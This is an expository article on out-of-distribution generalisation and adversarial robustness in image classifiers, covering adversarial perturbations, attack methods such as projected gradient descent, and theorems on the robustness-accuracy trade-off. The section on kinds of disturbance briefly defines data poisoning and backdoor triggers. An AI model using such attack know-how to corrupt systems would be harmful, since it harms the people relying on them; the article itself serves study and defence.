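# Out-of-distribution generalisation and robustness in learned systems: common causes and trade-offs

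## What is meant by generalisation and by robustness

Out-of-distribution generalisation and robustness describe how well a machine-learning system performs outside the conditions of its training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is correct performance on inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data, as when a network that has seen only photographs of dogs recognises a dog in a woodcut. Robustness is keeping the correct output despite changes that should not affect it. Neural networks can be brittle, meaning that they lack this property. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and changed the pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. The picture looked the same to a human eye, but GoogLeNet's label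 changed from "panda" to "gibbon".

Many networks that fail in this way also handle many inputs unlike those they were trained on. Whether these two behaviours have a common cause, and whether improving generalisation or robustness must worsen the other, depends on how the two terms are defined. The literature often conflates their definitions.

### Networks, training and features

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A network that classifies images takes a list of pixel values and computes a score for each possible label; the label with the highest score is its answer. It computes these scores in layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero.

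Training sets a network's weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is for a labelled example. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which shows for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. Gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the goal as finding weights that minimise the average loss over the data, but a low average does not guarantee good behaviour at every point.

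A network could reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, so developers keep a test set out of training. The share of test inputs the network gets right is its accuracy, called "clean" accuracy if the inputs have not been deliberately altered. The test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, with the same cameras and habits of framing and labelling, so a high score on it is weak evidence of accuracy on data from any other source.

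A network's representation of an input is the pattern of internal activations that encodes it. A feature is a property of the input that the network detects and uses, such as a striped texture or the word for a city. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, model a layer's activations as a sum of directions, one for each feature, each multiplied by the strength of that feature in the input. When a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, a condition called superposition, the directions must overlap. Directions are a better unit here than single neurons. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that the images that most excite a single unit and those that most excite a random mixture of units form equally coherent groups.

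### Kinds of shift

The simplest way for new data to differ from training data is in style or quality. Lighting, blur and noise are the standard examples for images, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the further example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. This is called covariate shift, which *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, while the relation of label to input, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same.

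Correlations between features and labels can also change after training. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses the Waterbirds dataset as its leading example. Most training pictures of water birds have water in the background, and most of those of land birds have land. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but not elsewhere, while the shape of the bird is a core feature. A network that relies on the background does well on most training pictures but fails on a duck photographed in a field. The formula for covariate shift still covers this case, because the bird determines the label both in training and elsewhere. But unlike blur, which requires the network to tolerate something new, Waterbirds requires it to have ignored a feature that was useful in training.

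Generalising to new combinations of known parts is harder still. For example, a network trained on red cubes and blue balls may have to name a blue cube. Both the colour and the shape are familiar, so a failure suggests that the network learned the pairs without separating colour from shape.

Some shifts are outside this topic, such as what *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance* calls concept shift, where the inputs stay the same but the correct labels change. No network can predict that change from old data. Wang and colleagues call performance under changed correlations "distribution robustness", so a paper with "robustness" in its title may be measuring OOD generalisation. "Effective robustness" also refers to OOD generalisation, and means accuracy under a shift beyond what ordinary test accuracy predicts.

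### Kinds of disturbance

Robustness is only meaningful relative to a specified change. The change may be to the input, either accidental, such as a dirty lens, or deliberate, such as an adversarial perturbation. An adversarial perturbation is a small input change that is chosen to cause an error but leaves the true answer the same.

The training data can change instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts poisoning and backdoors as attacks at training time. In poisoning, an attacker adds corrupted examples to the training set. In a backdoor attack, these examples train the network to misbehave whenever a trigger appears, such as a small sticker in the corner of an image. A robust training procedure would produce much the same network with or without the corrupted examples.

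Finally, the weights can change after training. Engineers may round them to fewer digits so that the network runs on cheaper hardware, or adjust them with brief further training on a new task. A network is robust to such changes if it still gives the same answers on its original task. None of these three properties implies another by definition, and a network that resists altered pixels may fail when its weights are rounded.

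### How large is a small change?

If a change to a two-pixel image raises one pixel by 0.03 and lowers the other by 0.04, the $\ell_1$ norm of the change is the sum of the absolute sizes, 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length, $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.04^2}=0.05$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest single change, 0.04. An $\ell_\infty$ limit therefore lets an attacker change every pixel, as long as no pixel changes by more than the limit.

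Suppose a classifier computes the score $3x_1+4x_2$ and labels an image "cat" when the score is above some threshold. The change just described moves the score by 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. A change of the same $\ell_2$ length that raises the two pixels by 0.03 and 0.04 moves it by 0.25. This is the largest shift that a change of length 0.05 can produce, because the change points in the same direction as the weights (3, 4).

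The Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the size of the input change, turns that observation into a guarantee. For this score, $L$ is 5 when the input change is measured in $\ell_2$ and 3 + 4 = 7 when it is measured in $\ell_\infty$. If the score for an image is 0.2 above the threshold, no change smaller than 0.2/5 = 0.04 in $\ell_2$ can flip the answer. The same reasoning works for deep networks, although their constants are hard to compute and the guarantees are often far too cautious. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) uses a local version of the constant that has to hold only near the data, because a classifier must switch from "cat" to "dog" somewhere and a steep switch does no harm where there are no images.

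Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on the large number of pixels in real images. If an image has $n$ pixels, a linear classifier's weights have average size $m$, and each pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that worsens the score, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. The effect grows with $n$, while the $\ell_\infty$ size of the change stays at $\epsilon$. They tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error to 99%.

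### Robust accuracy and the search for the worst case

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the worst perturbation of a stated size. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test examples $(x_i, y_i)$, Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, write it as

$$RA(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(\tilde{x})=y_i \ \text{ for all } \tilde{x} \text{ with } \|\tilde{x}-x_i\|\le\epsilon\big].$$

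The bracket equals 1 if the classifier is right at every point within distance $\epsilon$ of the test image, and 0 otherwise. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives ordinary accuracy.

Researchers cannot check every point within the permitted distance of an image, so they search for one where the loss is high. A gradient-based attack holds the model's weights fixed and computes, for each pixel, whether a slightly brighter value would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues then moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, the stronger attack that Mądry and colleagues adopted, takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls the image back whenever it exceeds the permitted distance. Researchers usually run it from several random starting points in case one run ends at a point where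 the loss is relatively low. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks would do little better.

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better search might find adversarial examples for more images. Certificates, such as the Lipschitz guarantee above, give a lower bound.

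### Good on average, wrong nearby

CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, illustrates the difference between generalisation and robustness. According to *Robust CLIP* (2024), it correctly labels 87.9% of the images in ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of everyday objects, and 59.6% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, without training on either collection. When an attacker may change each pixel by up to 2/255, accuracy falls to 0.0% and 0.1%. So for almost any cartoon dog that CLIP recognises, some invisible change to the image makes CLIP mislabel it. The first two figures are limited evidence of generalisation, because CLIP's web data almost certainly contained many drawings. The shift is larger for a model that has seen only photographs.

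The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Accuracy on cartoons is an average over a distribution of pictures that people drew. Robust accuracy is measured at the worst point in a small region around each picture. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if each can change by up to two steps in either direction, the region contains $5^{150{,}528}$ images. One misclassified image among them reduces the score for that picture to zero, but that image will practically never appear among the natural pictures used to calculate average accuracy.

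Szegedy and colleagues showed on handwritten digits that a network can withstand random noise far better than distortions chosen to make it fail. Its accuracy was 51% under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, but 0% under chosen distortions with about a sixteenth of that spread.

A model can easily be insensitive to perturbations and still be useless. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so no perturbation can change its output. Robust accuracy accounts for this by counting only predictions that are correct as well as stable.

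### Three claims and what would test them

The claim of a shared cause is that one thing in what networks learn produces both their OOD generalisation and their brittleness. A correlation across models cannot establish this, since size and data may drive both. Better evidence would come from changing the suspected mechanism, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether OOD accuracy and robustness to the named disturbance both change as predicted. If the intervention removes the brittleness but leaves OOD accuracy unchanged, the mechanism causes only the brittleness. Stevinson and colleagues ran the robustness half of such a test. They forced networks to represent features in overlapping directions and concluded that the overlap is "sufficient (though not necessary)" for adversarial vulnerability. The effect on OOD generalisation would have to be measured separately.

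A second claim is that a trade-off is unavoidable for the given data and permitted perturbation, meaning that no classifier, however it was obtained, can be both robust and as accurate as the best ordinary classifier. Only a proof can establish this, and its assumptions have to fit real data. Proofs exist for invented distributions. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a family of distributions in which many weak clues together give high accuracy, but a robust classifier has to ignore them all. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the result to a wide class of distributions on which no classifier withstands even modest perturbations.

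A single classifier that is both accurate and robust would refute, for its dataset, the claim that the two properties must conflict. Yang and colleagues argue that such a classifier must exist for common image benchmarks. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the closest test and training images with different labels are 0.220 apart in $\ell_\infty$, while the usual attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. When classes are that far apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at that attack size. The argument is limited because they measured a finite sample, and closer pairs may exist among images nobody collected. They also had to exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images from two of their four datasets. Prach and Lampert instead cite human vision, which is accurate and robust to tiny perturbations. Their argument is persuasive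 but slightly circular, because people also supplied the labels that define accuracy.

The remaining claim is that the trade-off is contingent, meaning that it appears under current training but could disappear with better training. There is little doubt that it appears now. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model had 99.5% clean accuracy. Only two robust models beat an ordinary model of matching design, each by about 0.4 points. But such a gap would be expected whether the trade-off is contingent or unavoidable. Support for the contingent claim would require showing that a change of method or more data shrinks the gap. A proof that the trade-off is unavoidable for the same images would refute it.

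Prach and Lampert constructed a case that falls between the two. Each input has a number of large coordinates, all +1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate whose sign is the label. The label is also a fixed but arbitrary function of the large coordinates. A classifier that reads the tiny coordinate is perfectly accurate until an attacker sets that coordinate to zero. A classifier that computed the label from the large coordinates would be perfectly robust, but because the function is arbitrary, the training examples give no information about combinations they don't include. Prach and Lampert use enough coordinates that the training set covers at most one combination in 64. A robust and accurate classifier therefore exists, but on average no learning method gets above 51% robust accuracy from that amount of data. "Unavoidable" can therefore mean that no such classifier exists, or that nobody could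 learn it from the examples available. Yang's distances are evidence only about whether one exists. Prach and Lampert's experiments are mildly encouraging about whether one can be learned, since robust performance on CIFAR-10 and two other image sets rose reliably as they added training data.

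## Features that predict well but are easily changed

One explanation of brittleness is that photographs contain many faint patterns that differ slightly, on average, between kinds of object. Each pattern alone is weak evidence of what the object is, and a tiny change to the pixels can reverse it, but thousands together identify the object almost perfectly. On this account, a network that adds them all up will be accurate on new photographs but also very easy to attack.

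### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, turned this idea into a model simple enough for a proof. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, $x_1$, which usually equals the label, and $d$ weak features, each of which is a small multiple of the label buried in noise:

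$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.95, $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 still has mean $0.03y$, but averaging divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$, to 0.01. The average therefore has the wrong sign only when the noise is more than three standard deviations in the direction opposite to $y$. A classifier that outputs the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

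An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can subtract $0.06y$ from each weak feature. This moves the mean of the average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$ without changing the noise, so accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The change is tiny compared with the noise in any one weak feature, which has a standard deviation of 1. The strong feature, $x_1$, is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attacker.

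A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of feature and get the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. If a classifier has ordinary error $\delta$, and the attacker can shift each feature by at least $2\eta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p=0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% ordinary accuracy the bound is 95%, and the classifier that reads only $x_1$ attains it.

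The proof rests on the fact that the attack gives the weak features of a +1 example exactly the distribution they have in a −1 example, and the reverse. On clean data the strong feature and the weak features indicate the same label with probability $p$ and conflict with probability $1-p$. Let $A$ be the probability that the classifier's answer contradicts both when they agree, and $B$ the probability that its answer matches the strong feature when they conflict. The weak features of a clean input always come from the right class, so both kinds of answer are errors:

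$$\delta = pA+(1-p)B .$$

Under attack the weak features always indicate the wrong class. Conflicts now have probability $p$, and the answers that used to be errors are correct. Robust accuracy is therefore at most

$$pB+(1-p)A\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)B+pA\big]=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta ,$$

where the inequality needs only $p\ge\tfrac12$. In numbers, conflicts make up 5% of clean inputs, so a classifier with 1% error can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of them. The attack turns 95% of inputs into conflicts, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

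For this distribution, the trade-off is unavoidable with any classifier and any amount of data. How far the result carries over to photographs depends on how closely they resemble the model, in which the class distributions overlap, no strong feature is always right, and an attacker can cover the whole distance $2\eta$ between the class averages.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. In a linear classifier each pixel is a feature, and a pixel helps under attack only if its correlation with the label is larger than roughly the permitted change $\epsilon$. Ordinary training, which tends to use every cue that lowers the loss, gave weight even to very weakly correlated pixels. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a threshold. They then trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly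 correlated pixels, and these classifiers were robust without adversarial training. As they added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. These results match the theory well, but they come from linear classifiers of digits, which are much simpler than deep networks.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested the account on deep networks. They define a feature as any function $f$ that computes a number from an image, scaled to mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$ is positive, so that its sign tends to match the label $y$. It is robustly useful if the expectation stays positive after an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for every image. In the example above, the attack lowers the expectation from 0.90 to 0.84 for the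 strong feature and from 0.03 to −0.03 for a weak feature, so the weak feature is useful but non-robust.

Ilyas and colleagues ran their main experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They first trained an ordinary network. For each training picture they then chose a new label, adjusted the pixels slightly until the network gave that label, and stored the adjusted picture under it. The adjustment had an $\ell_2$ size of at most 0.5, or about 0.009 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1 if spread evenly over the picture. To a person, the results look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a frog marked "horse". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unmodified photographs with correct labels.

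With randomly chosen new labels, the new network classified 63.3% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. The visible content of the training images had almost no relation to their labels, so the network must have learned mostly from the perturbations.

In a harsher version, every class took the label of the next class in the list, so all frogs were labelled "horse". A network that learned what frogs look like would call every clean frog a horse. Accuracy on clean images was still 43.7%. The same two tests on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad groups, gave 87.9% and 64.4%. The perturbation that turns a frog into a "horse" therefore contains patterns that also occur in real photographs of horses, and a network can recognise horses by them.

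Some visible information might have leaked into the labels, because the perturbations could slightly alter robust features too. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's finding that such leakage explains a small amount of the accuracy in the random-label version. It cannot easily explain the 43.7%, since in that version the visible features point to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran raised a more serious objection in a reply, where he constructed adversarial perturbations from which a new network cannot learn to classify clean images. At least some adversarial examples therefore exploit flaws of a particular network, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features need not be the only cause.

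If this account is right, independently trained networks should share weaknesses, because they learn from the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network. Five designs is a small sample, but the result is hard to explain if every network has its own arbitrary flaws.

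### Taking the fragile features out

If fragile features cause brittleness, removing them from the training images should produce a robust network without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues approximated this removal using an adversarially trained network. For each training photograph, they took another photograph at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the network's last hidden layer. They then gave the adjusted image the original's label. The image contained the features that the adversarially trained network detected in the original, while its other features came from the random photograph and had no relation to the label.

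Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy against $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original photographs. Training on a control set, built in the same way but from the activations of an ordinary network, gave 87.7% and 0.8%. The robustness therefore came from the features the images retained, not from the procedure that produced them.

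But the data account for only part of the difference. Adversarial training on the original photographs gave 82.5% robust accuracy at the same attack size. The gap was wider at size 0.5, where adversarial training gave 70.9% and ordinary training on the filtered images gave 21.9%.

In both experiments the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, so the results link brittleness to ordinary accuracy but provide little evidence about OOD generalisation. The experiments cannot show whether a faint pattern that separates the frogs from the horses in CIFAR-10 is a real property of the animals' skin or comes from the way people photographed them. If it comes from the photography, it is a spurious feature, and removing it would make the network both more robust and more accurate on other collections of photographs.

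*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also disputes what Ilyas and colleagues count as useful. It proposes a stricter test, under which a feature is useful only if it helps under different ways of training a network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, accept the mislabelling result but attribute it to interference between useful features inside the network. They also note that adversarial examples still have no widely accepted explanation.

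### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues presented their measurements of the distance between classes as a direct reply to Tsipras and colleagues. They proved that a nearest-class classifier would be both accurate and robust. They assume that any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart and that the attacker can move an image by less than $r$. The attacked image is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so its nearest class stays the same.

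The model with 10,000 weak features has no gap between its two classes, because normally distributed noise has no upper limit and makes them overlap. Its theorem also requires an attack as large as the distance between the class averages. But in the training sets that Yang and colleagues measured, the distance between the closest images with different labels was 3 to 36 times the usual attack size, after excluding a few duplicates and noisy images. So the theorem gives little reason to think that the trade-off is unavoidable for these images.

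That does not undermine the mislabelling experiment. Building Yang's classifier would require every possible picture of a cat, which no training set contains, and ordinary networks can still rely on fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple distribution on which many classifiers are perfectly accurate. Ordinary training produces a brittle one, and only adversarial training produces the one that is also robust. Tsipras and colleagues had already argued that a network that gets part of its accuracy from fragile features will lose that part when training removes them, even if a better classifier exists.

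### What limited data contribute

If a good classifier exists, something in training must prevent networks from learning it. One clue is the gap Yang and colleagues found between training and test images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% robust accuracy on training images but 44% on test images. The network was large enough to be robust and became so on the training images, but this robustness did not carry over to new images from the same source.

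They tried dropout, a standard remedy for poor generalisation that switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. They combined it with TRADES, a training method. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, which divides robust error into ordinary mistakes and "boundary error", where the network classifies an image correctly but a permitted perturbation can push it into another class. Developers can choose how heavily training penalises each part. At one setting, on photographs of house numbers, adding dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout had 96.7% clean accuracy. If clean and robust accuracy were simply in competition, one would not expect a single change to improve both.

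*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how robust training can reduce accuracy even when every added example is correct. Suppose that the true value of an input is $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2+\theta_3x_3$, with $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0$, and that the only training example is $(0,0,1)$. This example fixes $\theta_3$ but gives no information about the other two weights. If a learner picks the smallest weights that fit the example, it sets both of these to zero, which happens to be right for $\theta_2$ but is wrong for $\theta_1$.

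With the addition of the correctly labelled example $(1,1,0)$, whose value is 1, the smallest weights that fit are $\theta_1=\theta_2=0.5$. This improves the estimate of $\theta_1$ but worsens the estimate of $\theta_2$. The effect on test error depends on the test inputs. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently around zero, and $x_2$ has ten times the variance of $x_1$, the average squared error rises from 1 to $0.25+10\times0.25=2.75$ (in units of the variance of $x_1$). A third example that separated $x_1$ from $x_2$ would remove the error. The error rises here because the learner has too few examples and prefers small weights.

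Raghunathan and colleagues found the matching trend in CIFAR-10, where adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by less as they added training images. Tsipras and colleagues had reported an apparently opposite trend. With very few images, particularly of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, and it reduced accuracy only as the training set grew. Both trends could be real, and Raghunathan and colleagues point to a theoretical model by Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbations, the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training first widens with more data and then closes.

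The extra training data need not be labelled. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels a large pool of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains on all of them with adversarial perturbations. With 500,000 extra images, this raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network had 95.2% clean accuracy without the extra images and 96.4% with them, so the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training fell from 7.9 percentage points to 4.6. Comparing 91.8% with 95.2% would suggest that more than half of the loss had disappeared, but that comparison is less fair because only one of the two networks used the extra images.

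The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy also depends on the kind of disturbance. Training against rotations and small shifts of the image, instead of altered pixel values, improved both. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%.

### The cost from 2018 to 2026

Training a network to withstand altered pixels lowers its accuracy on unaltered images, and training against larger alterations lowers it more. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, an ordinary network had 92.2% accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel lowered this to 89.6%, up to 4/255 to 86.5%, and up to 8/255 to 79.6%. At the largest size, mixing unaltered images into the training recovered about five points but lowered robust accuracy by more than four.

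Later results on the same photographs are better. The 2018 and 2020 rows in the table below use changes of up to 8/255, and the last row comes from Bunzel's comparison.

| Source | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Clean accuracy, robust network | Loss in points | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, 2018 | 92.2% | 79.6% | 12.6 | 41.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020 | 95.2% | 87.3% | 7.9 | 45.8% |
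| Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020, with 500,000 unlabelled images | 96.4% | 91.8% | 4.6 | 58.5% |
| Bunzel, 2026 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 5.9 | 75.3% |

The networks and attacks differ from row to row, so small differences mean little, but robust accuracy has clearly improved a great deal. The loss of clean accuracy has roughly halved since 2018 but has not gone away, partly because ordinary networks have improved too. In 2026 the loss was 5.9 points. The most robust classifier misclassified 6.4% of clean images, about thirteen times the 0.5% misclassified by the best ordinary one.

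Researchers who work on adversarial training still treat the loss of clean accuracy as an open problem. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) describe the drop as significant and blame it on making one network learn to handle clean and perturbed images together. They train one copy of the network on clean images and another on perturbed ones, and average the copies' weights at intervals. They report a smaller trade-off than earlier methods gave, as one would expect if training is at least partly at fault.

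Of the three claims, the claim that the trade-off is contingent has the most support. Ordinary networks do rely on fragile features, and removing those features lowers accuracy under current training, but more data and better methods have made the drop smaller. The trade-off is unavoidable for the distribution in the theorem, but the distances between real images are evidence against extending that result to standard photographs. The better classifier may still be impossible to learn from a realistic number of examples, as in Prach and Lampert's construction. The claim of a shared cause has only partial support, because the mislabelling experiment connects adversarial brittleness with accuracy only on photographs from the same source. The same fragile features would also have to help on photographs from elsewhere, which neither Tsipras and colleagues nor Ilyas and colleagues measured.

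## What gradient descent chooses among possible solutions

If an accurate and robust classifier exists, as the distances between real images suggest, training must be failing to find it. A large network can fit its training examples in many ways that give different answers on other inputs. Implicit bias is a training algorithm's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. For one family of small networks, researchers have proved that this bias leads to an accurate but brittle network, even though an equally accurate and much more robust one exists.

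### Margins in weights and margins in inputs

The bias is easiest to see in a linear classifier with labels +1 and −1. The product $q$ of the classifier's score for an example and the example's label is positive when the answer is right. A common loss for the example is $e^{-q}$, which falls as $q$ grows but never reaches zero. Once the classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger. Doubling all the weights doubles every score but changes no answer, so the answers depend on the direction in which the weights grow.

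The examples with the lowest scores determine that direction. Two examples with $q=1$ and $q=2$ have losses of 0.37 and 0.14. After the weights grow tenfold, the losses are $e^{-10}$ and $e^{-20}$, and the first is about 22,000 times the second. Nearly all of the gradient then comes from the example with the lower score, so training changes the weight vector's direction to raise that score relative to the vector's length. The margin is the lowest score divided by the length of the weight vector, and training approaches the classifier with the largest margin. In a linear classifier, the margin is also the $\ell_2$ distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, so here the bias favours robustness.

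A two-layer ReLU network computes

$$N(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

where each term is one neuron with input weights $w_j$, a bias $b_j$ and an output weight $v_j$. Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, proved a similar result for such networks. Their theorem concerns gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, the direction of the full list of weights $\theta$ approaches a stationary point of the problem

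$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iN(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i.$$

Training therefore tends towards small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions) but may not be the best solution.

This margin is measured relative to the size of the weights and, unlike the margin of a linear classifier, need not correspond to any distance between inputs. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that a large margin in the weights can conflict with robustness. They considered $m$ training points of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, nearly orthogonal to one another. In every network that gradient flow can converge to, one perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, added to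 some points and subtracted from others, changes the answer for all of them, even though a network exists that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The theorem covers only the training points and requires fewer of them than dimensions, but in experiments with much larger training sets, the same perturbation still changed almost all the answers.

### A theorem about clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new test examples and large training sets. Its data form $k$ clusters, each with one label, and the centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal. A class can contain many clusters, as "animal" contains cats, frogs and horses. The training set needs about $k\ln^2 d$ examples, enough to include every cluster.

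They proved that, with high probability, every stationary point classifies new examples from these clusters correctly, however many neurons the network has. If each label covers a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes the answer for almost any new example. They also constructed a network with one neuron per cluster that is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$.

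Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and $k$ is 100, with 50 clusters for each label, exactly orthogonal centres and no noise. Each centre $\mu_j$ has length 100, and any two are about 141 apart. The midpoint between two centres with different labels is about 71 from each, so no classifier can be robust at every centre to perturbations much longer than that.

A linear classifier can get every centre right by adding up all the cluster directions:

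$$f(x)=w\cdot x,\qquad w=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{k}y_j\mu_j.$$

At any cluster centre, that cluster's term contributes 1 or −1 to the score and the other 99 terms contribute nothing. But $w$ has length $\sqrt{k/d}=0.1$, so a step of length 10 parallel to $w$ can bring the score to zero. This step moves the input by only 1 along each of the 100 cluster directions. For a positive example at a centre, it lowers that cluster's term from 1 to 0.99, and the other 99 terms each contribute −0.01, which cancels the remaining 0.99.

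In the robust network, the neuron for cluster $j$ computes $\max(0,\,4\mu_j\cdot x/d-2)$, which is 2 at its own centre and 0 at every other. Because of the bias of −2, an input at another centre has to move more than 50 towards $\mu_j$ before this neuron's output rises above 0, so a hundred small moves no longer add up. The attacker has to move the input 50 back along its own cluster's direction, which brings the output to zero, and slightly more than 50 towards a cluster with the other label. The total distance is $\sqrt{50^2+50^2}\approx 71$. The general theorem also covers noisy clusters and guarantees a much smaller distance, $\sqrt d/8$, or 12.5 here.

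The sizes of the weights may explain why training does not find the robust network. The table compares three designs, each with the smallest weights that let it give every centre a score of exactly 1.

| Network | Sum of squared weights | Distance at which the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two neurons, each adding up the cluster directions of one label | 0.28 | 10 |
| One neuron per cluster, without biases | 2 | 14 |
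| One neuron per cluster, with biases as above | 200 | 71 |

The most robust network needs about 700 times the squared weight of the most brittle one. Most of this comes from the biases, which have to be large to match the weighted inputs because they multiply a constant 1, while the weights multiply inputs of length 100.

The table is only a guide, since training may stop at a stationary point that does not have the smallest weights. Frei and colleagues worked directly from the stationarity conditions, which require each neuron's input weights to be a weighted sum of the training examples that activate it. They showed that all clusters contribute similar amounts to the network, so it is sensitive to movement along all $k$ directions at once, much like the linear classifier.

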